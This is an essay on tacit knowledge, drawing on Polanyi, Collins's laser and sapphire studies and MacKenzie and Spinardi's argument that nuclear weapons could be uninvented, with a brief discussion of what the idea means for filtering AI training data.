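# Tacit knowledge and whether weapons can be uninvented: the sociological argument and what it means for AI models

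## Knowledge that documents do not carry

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without having put it into words, and that they perhaps could not put into words if they tried. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that someone has recorded in words, symbols, diagrams or computer code, so that others can store and copy it without its author. A bread recipe is explicit, while a baker's sense of when the dough has been kneaded enough is tacit until somebody finds a way to write it down, which scholars call codification.

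Sociologists of science have argued that much of the skill behind nuclear and other weapons is like a baker's, in that it can't be fully written down. If they are right, a stolen blueprint is less useful than it looks, and a skill that nobody practises can be lost when the last people who had it die. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded in 1995 that nuclear weapons could, in a qualified sense, be "uninvented". The argument predates today's AI systems, but it bears on them because those trained on text have to start from what people have written.

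### Polanyi's cyclist

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi (1891–1976), a Hungarian physician turned physical chemist who gave up his chair of chemistry at Manchester in 1948 for one in social studies. He wrote at the start of *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in Holton, 1992, *Michael Polanyi and the History of Science*).

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, developed the idea using the example of cycling. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how. She may even have a false theory of how she does it and still ride just as well. Recognition works similarly. Medical students read about the symptoms of a disease in a textbook but still have to see patients to learn what it looks like. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the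 man only when he saw a film of him walking.

Polanyi attributed this to attention. Someone performing a skill attends to the whole task and relies on the parts without attending to them; a batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. The performer is therefore badly placed to report the parts. An observer can do better, and Polanyi granted that motion studies recover some of the movements that make up a skill, but he denied that a list of movements would ever be enough to teach it. A learner who has mastered each movement separately still has to find the knack of combining them, which no instruction can give him.

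He also held that every explicit statement depends on tacit understanding in whoever reads it. The sociologist Harry Collins took up this point in *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), observing that nobody could list all the rules by which a pupil knows when two *x*'s in an algebra problem mean the same thing. The claim is probably true, but it is too general to help here. Instructions for a bookcase also depend on tacit understanding, and most people can follow them because they already have it. For a weapon, or any hard technique, what matters is whether a particular text leaves out something that a particular reader lacks.

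Polanyi cared about this for political reasons. In 1935 he talked in Moscow with the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin, and was struck that the Bolsheviks claimed scientific certainty for their doctrine yet denied that independent scientific thought existed. Holton reports that he came home eager to defend the freedom of scientists to choose their own problems. In Britain, J. D. Bernal's *The Social Function of Science* (1939) called for state planning of research, and in 1940 Polanyi and others formed a society to resist such planning.

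In *The Republic of Science*, Polanyi (1962) used a jigsaw puzzle to argue against central direction of research. Helpers who watch one another and respond to each new piece will finish sooner than helpers who take orders from one person, because nobody at the centre can see every opening. He also argued that the methods of research are tacit, meaning they are hard to put into words and pass only from master to apprentice, so a ministry has no manual from which to direct the work. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in a CIA journal, Michael Aaron Dennis describes the outlook behind these arguments as a conservative, anti-statist ideology.

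Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge may be sound whatever he wanted to use it for, but it needs checking on cases he did not choose, such as weapons. When he wrote that nobody could steer science towards public purposes, he explicitly excluded government and industrial laboratories, and a government programme built the first atomic bombs.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

Sociologists kept Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge and mostly dropped his politics. Shapin remarks in *An Example of the Good Life* (2011) that scholars cite Polanyi much more often than they read him. Collins's 1974 study gave them firmer evidence to cite, because it traced how a technique spread and where it stalled.

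Early in 1970 a Canadian defence research laboratory announced the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser, a gas laser that ran at about twice the pressure anyone else had managed. The laboratory had had one working since 1968 but had kept it secret. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built such a laser or were trying to. Two were government laboratories, including a defence laboratory he called Grimbledon, and five were university departments. He interviewed members of all seven, and later visited the five North American laboratories through which the technique had reached Britain. The laser was a good subject because success was easy to recognise from whether the apparatus produced a beam.

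Nobody Collins spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged people with one. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved somebody moving for a long stay. A single visit was often not enough, and groups went home, failed, and telephoned again.

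It also mattered that the informant had built a laser himself. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed. A lack of detail in journal articles cannot explain those failures, because the learners could ask the informant questions. But these are only two cases, and the informant could tell them only what he knew.

The successful builders were not fully aware of what they knew either. One respondent had four mutually contradictory theories of how his laser worked. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, and a laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with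 lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000, which a conversation between rival British groups would have saved.

Scientists had, though, deliberately left much of the missing information out of their papers. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the thing but never enough for anyone else to do it. University groups feared that bigger laboratories would take their ideas, so they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered little. Collins did not rule out that somebody might build the laser from publications alone, and he thought his case untypically favourable to his thesis because the field was so new. He also mentioned a recent article with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Staff at an American university were then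 trying to follow it, and had begun by telephoning its authors.

Nearly fifty years later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), he told the story more strongly. He recalled "very good information in the journals", whereas his original paper had dismissed the early articles as little more than priority claims. But he also named one cause of failure. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire from it to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. An author could have explained this in two sentences in 1970 if anyone had realised that it mattered.

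### Two tests and what they miss

Researchers infer tacit knowledge from two signs. Experts rely on judgment they cannot reduce to rules, and people who copy from documents alone fail but succeed after working beside someone who has done the job.

Weapons designers are the standard example of expert judgment, and "judgment" is their own word for it. Dennis reports that the American weapons laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a designer who can predict the effect of a seemingly minor change. But the evidence for this kind of skill is largely testimony, and experts can be poor witnesses to what they know. Polanyi said this of cyclists, and he cited an experiment that shows the problem. The psychologists Lazarus and McLeary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect the shock at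 the right syllables, but when asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones. The experimenters knew the right ones and could have written them down. When an expert cannot state a rule, somebody else may still be able to.

Experts can also have an interest in claiming that some knowledge is tacit. A laboratory must keep a designer whose judgment no manual can replace, and Polanyi's case against central planning depended on knowledge that nobody could put into words. But scientists can have a reason to understate how much skill their work takes. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, points out that they rarely publish how hard an experiment was, because the conventions of scientific writing make the admission look like weakness.

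Failed copying is better evidence because it rests on what people manage to do, not on what they say about themselves. Ernest Lawrence invented the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, and he and his group at Berkeley published many papers on it in the 1930s. According to Dennis, other laboratories still often could not build one without help from one of Lawrence's students. But these failures may have other causes. The copier may not have the right equipment or materials, or the document may simply be incomplete.

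Collins's later study of sapphire shows how hard it is to tell these apart. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time after being set vibrating. Western laboratories could not match the measurements until 1999, and for much of that period they could not be sure whether the Russians had a better technique or better crystals. A group in Glasgow succeeded after a Moscow physicist had twice come to work with them. One thing they learned from him was to hang the crystal on a very short thread. The Moscow group's book, available in English since 1985, included a drawing with a short thread, but readers could easily assume the drawing was only schematic. The book also recommended a film of fat, suggesting pork fat, where the thread touched the crystal. It did not specify how much, and Collins thought there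 were no words for the right amount, which the Glasgow experimenters learned to judge by eye.

One more sentence in the book could have given the length of the thread. The grease is a better candidate for knowledge that no text conveys, though a measurement might convey even that. Collins's definition of tacit knowledge covers both, because it includes things that scientists pass on by personal contact but that "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans define it more narrowly, as knowledge that people can gain only through social interaction, and the length of a thread would hardly qualify. Collins has elsewhere divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, roughly the unwritten, the bodily and the social, but the two tests by themselves do not separate these kinds.

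### Text, language models and filtering

A language model is a computer program that calculates how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, given the preceding text. It does this with a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps that use billions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer starts with random numbers and runs the network over a vast collection of web pages, books, papers and code. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of words the network comes to predict well, which requires it to pick up grammar, many facts and some of the patterns of people's reasoning. Further training makes it into an assistant that answers questions. In pretraining data filtering, the developer uses keyword lists or smaller programs to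 remove documents on a chosen subject, such as work with dangerous pathogens. This is done before training starts so that the model does not learn their content.

A filter of this kind acts on documents, so its value depends on whether the missing knowledge cannot be written down or just hasn't been, the two cases joined by Collins's "or". If part of a weapon-maker's skill cannot be written down, a model will not find it in any text, and the filter has nothing to remove. If that part is only unwritten, the protection lasts until someone publishes it or a model pieces it together from texts that never quite state it. The people who struggled with the laser and the sapphire lacked some knowledge that a sentence could have supplied and some that perhaps no sentence could, and at the time they had no way to tell which was which. The same question is open for weapons.

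## Three kinds of tacit knowledge: unwritten, bodily and social

Collins later decided that his early work had conflated several kinds of tacit knowledge, and in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) he separated them by what keeps each from being written down. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what people can do with their bodies without being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and people acquire it by living among those who have it. He graded the relational kind as weak, the somatic as medium and the collective as strong, according to how hard each is to make explicit.

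In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins gives one reason why nobody had separated the three kinds before. They mostly occur together, and they feel the same to the person who lacks them, because whichever kind is missing, the learner has to spend time with someone who has it.

In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), the philosopher Tim Thornton quotes the book at length to criticise it, and lists four senses that Collins gives the word "explicit". People can make something explicit by elaborating on it, by transforming it into another form, by building a machine that does it, or by explaining it scientifically. A skill can be explicit in one of these senses but not in another, as cycling is.

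### Relational: what nobody has written down

Relational knowledge stays tacit, in Collins's words, "for no deep reason". People leave it unsaid because they don't want to share it, don't have time to explain it, or assume the other person already knows it.

Sometimes people leave knowledge unwritten to keep it secret, as the university laser groups did with their visitors. Sometimes writing it down would be too much work, or a journal has no room for it. A storekeeper who knows where ten thousand parts are kept could dictate a catalogue, but it's easier to ask him.

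Other knowledge has to be shown. Collins calls it ostensive knowledge, meaning that pointing, demonstrating or feeling conveys what words, diagrams and photographs do not. It fits least well among the kinds of knowledge that could be written down, but it belongs there because a better vocabulary or a measuring instrument may let people describe what they cannot describe today.

The last two reasons don't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. One is that a new and difficult experiment has an indefinite number of variables that might matter, and the expert and the learner may be attending to different ones. The expert then doesn't realise what the learner needs to be told, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. Collins calls this mismatched salience, and the laser builders who stood their capacitor on the bench are an example. The other is that the expert may do something important without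 noticing it, and an apprentice may pick up the habit without either of them knowing. Collins's example is the varnish that Stradivari used on his violins and handed on to his apprentices. Collins wrote in 2000 that people had only just recognised the varnish's importance.

All of this could be written down, but only, as Collins says, "a bit at a time". An expert can answer almost any particular question about an experiment, but he can't write a complete manual because he can't foresee every question a stranger will need to ask.

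### Somatic: balancing a bicycle

Polanyi also gave a formula for what his cyclist does. A rider who starts to tip must steer into a curve on the side towards which she is tipping. The radius of the curve, *r*, should be proportional to the square of her speed, *v*, divided by the angle of imbalance, *α*:

*r* ∝ *v*² / *α*

A rider travelling at speed *v* round a curve of radius *r* accelerates sideways at *v*²/*r*. If the rider leans by a small angle *α*, in radians, gravity's toppling effect is proportional to *gα*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The two balance when *r* is about *v*²/(*gα*). At 5 metres per second, a rider leaning five degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At 10 metres per second, the radius is about 117 metres.

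Nobody rides by working through this formula, because human nerves are too slow and the rider would fall before finishing the calculation. But Collins points out, in an article that Thornton quotes, that a robot with much faster reactions might ride that way. Collins also mentions cycling on the Moon, where gravity is weaker and a bicycle would topple more slowly, as evidence that how people experience knowledge depends on the bodies they happen to have.

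Collins treats typing similarly. A beginner follows rules about which finger goes where, and a skilled typist who goes back to those rules slows down. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought this revealed something about the nature of skill, but Collins thinks it only reveals something about people, since a machine could scan a clearly printed page and type it as fast as any typist without having this problem.

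So somatic knowledge can in principle be written down, and machines can perform at least some of it, but that doesn't mean a person can learn it by reading. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle is true and complete enough for its purpose, but it doesn't help a child learn to ride. Even a text that leaves nothing out can fail to teach a physical skill, because the reader has to practise. Practice may or may not require a teacher, and plenty of children learn to balance with no instruction beyond being told to keep pedalling.

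### Collective: riding in traffic

A robot that could balance a bicycle perfectly would still not be fit to ride through a city. It would have to judge whether a driver who slows down is giving way or looking for an address, whether a ring of the bell is a warning or an insult, and when everyone ignores a red light. Local riders know these conventions, which differ between cities and change over time, so a list that was correct in one place and year would mislead in another. Cycling is therefore partly somatic and partly collective, and Collins complains that some readers treat a whole craft as an example of only one kind of tacit knowledge.

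His other example is the master baker. In the book's appendix on baking, he grants that machines can do much of what the baker does. But he thinks they can't take over the judgment of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the people who eat the bread.

Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, compares the individual to a thermometer dipped in a liquid. A person's fluency in a language depends on the surrounding society, just as the thermometer's reading depends on the liquid. The same is true of smaller communities, including scientific specialties, each of which has its own way of talking. Collins also tests whether a group shares this kind of knowledge by considering how hard it is for an outsider to pass as a member. Anyone whose face is hidden can pass as brown-haired by lying. Passing as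 a physicist when questioned by a physicist is much harder, because it requires understanding that people pick up only by taking part in the community.

Collins says that collective tacit knowledge, the strong kind, can't be written down "as far as we can foresee", by which he means that small steps from present knowledge won't get there. He allows that some genius may explain the social tomorrow. His claim is therefore weaker than saying that collective knowledge can never be written down, and it depends on nobody yet having a theory of the social.

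The social theorist Stephen Turner doubts that collective tacit knowledge exists. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins confuses "social" with "collective": his evidence shows that people learn by interacting, but he concludes that the group itself possesses knowledge. If Turner is right, each rider in the city has her own habits, adjusted to other people's, and the riders hold no further knowledge jointly. A newcomer would still have to ride among them to learn. But the argument that such knowledge differs in principle from other tacit knowledge would be much weaker, because it might be possible to study each person's habits separately.

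### What the visits to Moscow and Glasgow transferred

Collins's study of sapphire provides a real list on which to test the classification. Physicists express how long a crystal rings as its quality factor, or *Q*. The Moscow group reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature, while nobody elsewhere had got above about 50 million. The gap mattered because physicists wanted a material with a high *Q* for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors.

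Contact alone didn't close the gap. In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group tried it in twenty different suspensions over three weeks but got no reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal wasn't as good as he had said. They still trusted him, because they had watched him work and seen his predictions come true. In June 1999, after another week with him and another crystal, they passed 100 million.

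Collins sorted what they had learned by why it had not appeared in print. In the terms of his later book, almost all of it would count as relational tacit knowledge.

| What the Glasgow group learned | Why papers had not conveyed it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory runs do not need the best vacuum, and a poorer one halves the pumping time | Authors rarely report it, or do not see that a reader needs it | Relational |
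| A very short thread wastes fewer set-ups | The length looks like a matter of convenience | Relational |
| The clamp may need tiny adjustments again and again | No exact words exist for a degree of care | Relational, by showing |
| Fine silk is more forgiving than wire | The two groups attended to different things, and the science was still emerging | Relational |
| How much grease the thread should carry | The same, and no vocabulary for the amount | Relational and partly somatic |
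| How long to keep trying before believing a reading | Scientists leave difficulty out of their papers | Relational, perhaps partly collective |

Grease is the hardest item to classify. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by drawing it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow experimenters adopted the ear method but found that some people's skin was too dry, so they began recording in their notebook which colleague had greased which thread. This is a kind of codification, but it is of little use to anyone without access to those colleagues. Judging the amount of grease by eye is partly a somatic skill, since the experimenters couldn't quantify it.

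The leader of the Glasgow group thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value after getting it several times in a morning, whereas Checkhov would vary the set-up by tiny amounts for days before he believed it. Much of this could be published. Collins suggests that authors report how many months and runs an experiment took at first, and how many it takes now. A table of runs might not show when a careful physicist should stop, and that judgement resembles the baker's standard for a loaf.

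He found no sign that the deepest sort of knowledge in his scheme, the kind that people use in speaking their own language, had passed between the two groups. Both already had it, because they were trained physicists who shared what he calls the broad language of science. The measurement could still have depended on such knowledge, since a visit reveals only what one group knows and the other doesn't. A reader without training in physics who tried to follow the Moscow book would have had a longer list of things to learn.

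In July 1999 an Australian group briefly mentioned that it had replicated the Russian results independently, using a tungsten wire. Collins gives no details, but if the claim holds, visiting Moscow was not the only way to get the missing knowledge, since people can sometimes reinvent what nobody has told them.

### Is it only a matter of cost?

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000), the economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued that most of what people call tacit is ordinary knowledge that nobody has codified, because codifying it would cost more than it would earn. The boundary between tacit and explicit knowledge therefore shifts as incentives change. For example, a manual for a technique that only three laboratories use would never repay the cost of writing it, but somebody would write one if three thousand factories needed the technique.

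Much of the sapphire list fits this well. A sentence about thread length would have taken almost no effort to write, but its author had little reason to write it, and a rival would have benefited. Collins's proposal that scientists report the difficulty of their experiments fits too, because such a report hurts the author's reputation while saving other people months of work.

Collins doesn't dispute the economists' main point about relational knowledge either, and says there is little in the way of "cannot" about it. But his classification suggests two limits to their argument. One is collective knowledge, which on his account nobody yet knows how to codify at any price. The other is that incentives only work on people who know they have something to sell. This seems to me the more serious limit, because it holds even if Turner is right about collective knowledge. No fee would have induced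 Stradivari to record a property of his varnish that he hadn't noticed. Similarly, an employer who pays an expert to write down everything he thinks important will still miss whatever the expert doesn't realize is important.

People can also mistake a technique that has become easy for one that has been codified. Collins describes four ways in which a difficult procedure becomes routine. People talk and watch each other until the obscure parts become obvious. Science advances and explains what practitioners had been doing without knowing it. Somebody builds the procedure into a ready-to-use machine. Or the skill spreads, still tacit, until most people in the field have it. In this last case the technique becomes cheaper and more common but the documents are no better than before, so an economist who saw only the falling cost might wrongly conclude that the knowledge had been written down.

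The economists' account is probably the better default. It explains most of what the visits supplied, and it makes the testable prediction that less knowledge will stay tacit when the reward for writing it down rises. Where experts have had strong reasons to write down what they know and readers still can't do the job, the effort of writing it down is not a sufficient explanation.

### Does the knowledge belong to anyone?

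Thornton objects that Collins has stopped talking about knowledge. According to Collins, the fact that a machine could ride by the formula makes that aspect of cycling "not quite so tacit after all". But a human cyclist still rides as she did before, still can't say how, and may never have heard of the robot. Thornton asks why a machine elsewhere should change the status of what she knows, and calls this supposed effect "action at a distance". He concludes that Collins is describing the task and whether something could carry it out by rule, rather than how a person knows how to do it.

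Early builders of the laser copied working designs, so their lasers had a short top lead, though the builders didn't know that its length mattered. Collins presents this as a case of knowing more than one realises. Thornton replies that nobody knew anything about the lead, because the builders got the right length by copying and weren't responding to the length itself. Anyone who claims that some knowledge is tacit has to show both that it is tacit and that it is knowledge, and the more thoroughly hidden it is, the harder it is to show that it is knowledge.

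This seems right as a point about the word "knowledge", but it weakens the sociologists' use of the idea less. If a laboratory can build a working laser by copying another but can't build one from the papers, the papers didn't convey something it needed, whether or not a philosopher would call that knowledge. Whether a technique will spread often depends on facts about the task. But someone can move from the task to a person without noticing, and wrongly infer that because a formula for riding a bicycle exists, a person who reads it can ride.

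Soler and Zwart (2015), in *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge*, propose that anyone who calls knowledge tacit or explicit should say for whom, at what time, and in which of Collins's four senses of "explicit". They also suggest that knowledge might move between some of his three categories, a possibility they say Collins did not consider. Knowledge about the grease might move in this way if something once judged by eye became a number that an author had neglected to print.

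### A test for claimed cases

When someone calls a skill tacit, it helps to ask whether it is unwritten, unwritable, or unknown even to the people who practise it. These categories don't correspond to Collins's three kinds, since his relational knowledge includes both secrets that experts keep and habits they have never noticed. Each category also requires different evidence.

If a skill is merely unwritten, a practitioner can answer a direct question about it, and a stranger who reads the answer does better. For example, a practitioner can easily tell someone the length of the sapphire thread.

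Calling a skill unwritable requires much more evidence. Practitioners must have tried to describe it, with a real motive to succeed. Competent readers with the right equipment must have failed to learn it from the description, while people who came to watch and practise succeeded. Even then, the evidence shows only that these writers failed to teach these readers. Balancing a bicycle is unwritable for a child because no text can replace practice, but a fast enough robot might need only the formula.

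When practitioners don't know what their success depends on, interviews and manuals can't capture it. One indirect sign of such knowledge is that work goes well for years and then goes wrong after a change that everyone thought trivial, such as a new supplier or a different room. This seems to have happened with Fogbank, a material in some American nuclear warheads. Another sign is that newcomers succeed when they copy everything and fail when they copy only what their teachers say is important. Once somebody finds the cause, it may fit into one sentence, and the knowledge is then as easy to publish, or to keep secret, as any other.

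## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

In *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), a group of Harvard scholars compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire and concluded that nobody could undo it. They wrote that the knowledge of how to reinvent the weapons would remain even if governments destroyed every arsenal.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, doubted that all of it would remain. The two sociologists, both at the University of Edinburgh, accepted that much of the explicit knowledge is public for good, because the weapons laboratories and researchers in neighbouring fields had been releasing it for half a century. But they argued that explicit knowledge isn't enough to build a weapon. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

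1. Designing and producing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. People get this tacit knowledge by working alongside someone who has it, or they re-create it by practice, which may be as hard as it was the first time.
3. If the work stops and no new generation learns it, the tacit knowledge dies with the people who hold it.
4. After a long enough gap, therefore, anyone who wanted nuclear weapons would have to reinvent them, and couldn't simply copy the old ones from surviving documents and hardware.

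They suggested that two generations might be long enough. Uninvention in this sense need not be permanent. Some archaeologists now make flint tools and believe they have relearned the Stone Age skill, which had long been extinct in industrial societies. They had no instructions to follow and can't be sure that they work the way their ancestors did.

The premises also don't establish how much harder reinvention would be than copying. A state that had kept its old documents might lose only a few months if tacit knowledge is a small part of the work, but might have to repeat most of the original effort if it is a large part. MacKenzie and Spinardi refused to quantify the difference. Nearly every past programme had to produce its own fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction) while designing the weapon, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have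 taken.

*Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the version of the article that MacKenzie included in a book, offers three bodies of evidence that developing nuclear weapons requires tacit knowledge: the wartime history of Los Alamos, the testimony of weapons designers, and the slow progress of later national programmes, including two that set out to copy an American bomb. It describes this evidence as suggestive but not conclusive.

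### What the physicists expected in 1942

Physicists at first underestimated how many people Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, would need. In May 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. That autumn the physicist John Manley planned a laboratory for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries, and Oppenheimer enlarged the plan only slightly. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining, because he thought putting a bomb together would be easy once somebody had produced the nuclear material. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

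Manley's plan is a fairer comparison for the staff of 3,000 than Oppenheimer's six people, because Oppenheimer was counting only theorists. The staff still outgrew Manley's plan about seventyfold. Some of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium at Los Alamos instead of at the site that produced it. But according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, most of the unexpected growth came from engineering that the physicists had assumed would be simple.

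The number of staff shows how much work there was, but not how much of it was tacit. A tax office also employs thousands of people, and most of their work follows written rules. One of the worst shocks at Los Alamos came in 1944, when a physical property of plutonium forced the laboratory to abandon a design. Once the physicists had measured that property, they could write down the result.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the physicists may have lacked only explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but add that the historians who wrote it weren't asking this question.

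Better evidence comes from the case of Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid flow who came to help at Los Alamos. According to an official history, the theorists' work on one problem had been "too formal and mathematical", and most of the simple intuitions that gave them a physical understanding of it came from talking to him. They were some of the best physicists in the world and had every relevant publication, yet they still learned from talking to someone who had spent years on such problems. This resembles what Collins found among the laser builders, though it is a single episode that participants reported afterwards.

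### The designers' testimony

Between 1989 and 1991 the two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Most came from Los Alamos or from Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, founded in California in 1952. Some were designers and others specialists in the computer programs that designers use. The interviews covered only unclassified matters, so they dealt with how people design weapons rather than the features of particular weapons. The sociologists found interviewees by starting with people well known outside the laboratories and following their contacts. They say the sample leans towards senior staff and don't claim it is representative.

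By the late 1980s these laboratories had put enormous effort into making their knowledge explicit. A design program could be a million lines long and run on some of the world's fastest computers. Yet the interviewees said that even the best programs left out important physics and that designers had to adjust them to match the results of test explosions. One said the programs explained at most 95 per cent of the phenomena, and sometimes only half. Another said that a program could predict a test correctly without anyone knowing why.

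Designers fill the gap with judgment. They have a feel for what will work, which parts of a calculation to trust, and whether a small difference in age or manufacture will matter. Younger designers acquire this judgment by taking their calculations to senior colleagues, who criticise the work, often harshly. One interviewee said a new designer with the right background in physics needs five years to become useful, and another said real training may take ten.

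Two interviewees put the number of good nuclear weapon designers in the United States in the late 1980s at about fifty, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. A third counted about seventy at the two laboratories together, so there is evidently no precise definition of a good designer. By any of these counts, though, a few dozen retirements could remove most of the country's experienced designers.

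One designer told the sociologists that he had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and had failed because the subject was "too dynamic". This is the most interesting item in the interviews, because he had a reason to succeed and didn't need to withhold secrets from readers who had clearances. But his failure doesn't show that nobody could write the knowledge down. He didn't describe competent readers studying a finished text and failing to learn from it. "Too dynamic" may also mean that the field was changing faster than he could write, which is a common problem with textbooks. If so, the task would get easier once design work stopped.

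In their academic work, MacKenzie and Spinardi say that the designers' knowledge has not been codified and perhaps could not be. Their 1995 newspaper article for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, is less careful and describes tacit knowledge as the kind that "cannot be written down". The interviews support the cautious wording. Designers still relied on unwritten knowledge after decades of well-funded attempts to write things down, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain why all of it remained unwritten. But the interviews don't show how much more could be written down with a more determined attempt.

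### Reasons to discount the testimony

When they were interviewed, the designers had an obvious interest in saying that their work depended on judgment. Opponents of nuclear testing wanted a comprehensive ban, and the laboratories' main argument against one was that designers who couldn't test would lose their skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves acknowledge that some of the testimony may be the self-justification of an elite whose jobs were at risk.

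They reply that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban didn't deny that tacit knowledge mattered. They also point out that none of the computer specialists claimed that their programs were sufficient, even though this would have made their own work more important, and some gave good reasons for thinking that the programs weren't.

The point about the computer specialists is the stronger of the two, because those specialists would have gained by saying the opposite. Even so, they worked for the same laboratories and had spent their careers supporting designers. The replies also help less with the evidence about production. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a statement that documentation has never been exact enough to guarantee that a factory can reproduce a weapon, and that factory workers learn to bridge the gaps. They also report that, for each weapon system, designers at Livermore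 were judging 150 to 200 requests a month about whether a slightly damaged part was still acceptable. Both claims may well be right, but they come from a report that Livermore staff wrote for Congress in 1987, which MacKenzie and Spinardi single out as part of the campaign against a test ban.

A different objection is that, even if the designers were honest, their experience may not apply to simpler weapons. Nearly all of them had worked on sophisticated weapons, which the armed services wanted to be small and light for their power. Such designs leave little margin for error, and everyone involved agrees that they require experienced judgment. One interviewee said that with larger and more basic weapons, much of the physics is "quite forgiving". MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the role of judgment in simpler weapons is open to dispute and that they can't generalise to them from these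 interviews. They rely instead on the histories of countries that were building their first bomb.

This objection weakens the argument more than the one about motives does, because it implies that a gap in weapons work might uninvent only the more advanced designs. Even if the interviewees were right about everything, a state that had stopped for two generations might be unable to remake its last missile warheads but still able to make something like its first bomb. Christopher Ford of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, similarly wrote in a 2010 paper, quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, that there are many levels of knowledge of weapons design. Some experts told him that people who had never built or tested the current American designs might hardly be able to rebuild them quickly and reliably.

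### Losing the skill while keeping the weapons

In 1995, the premise that skill is lost when the people who have it die had less direct evidence than the argument's other premises. It was a forecast based on how long designers took to train and how few of them there were. No established nuclear power had stopped designing weapons for long enough to test it.

The designers themselves were worried. In 1993, after the United States had stopped testing, Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and retired staff to discuss the laboratory's future. One of them said that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons. No one disagrees in the published record. MacKenzie and Spinardi call it accidental uninvention when a state keeps its arsenal but the people who know from experience how the weapons behave retire and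 die.

People might not notice such a loss. A test explosion shows whether a design works, regardless of anyone's reputation, so while testing continues a designer with poor judgment will sooner or later be embarrassed. Without tests, only other designers can judge whether a designer is competent. The participant who suggested giving up the capability also feared that plenty of people would be willing to certify untested weapons, and some older interviewees remembered colleagues trusting their calculations too much during the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961. Designers may therefore become more confident as they become less experienced, so a laboratory's own assurance that it has kept its skills is weak evidence that it has.

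### Three limits

MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons for not overstating how far a loss of tacit knowledge would force people to start again. One is that everybody now knows the task is possible. A child who has seen his older sister ride a bicycle still has to learn to ride, but he won't conclude after a few falls that nobody can. Similarly, the Soviet Union made only a modest research effort until 1945, when it saw that the bomb worked, felt threatened by it and gave the project top priority. Britain's first test, in 1952, weakened the belief in France that only a superpower could build a bomb. Later programmes could also save resources by concentrating on approaches that had already succeeded. People seem unlikely to forget that the bomb is possible or which approaches worked.

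Some of the skills needed to build nuclear weapons are also used in civil nuclear power and conventional arms production. South Africa's engineers, for example, became more competent through foreign cooperation on nuclear power that didn't directly assist its weapons programme. If a disarmed country kept these industries, their workers would keep using part of the tacit knowledge and pass it on to new generations. The premise that tacit knowledge dies out would then hold only for the rest.

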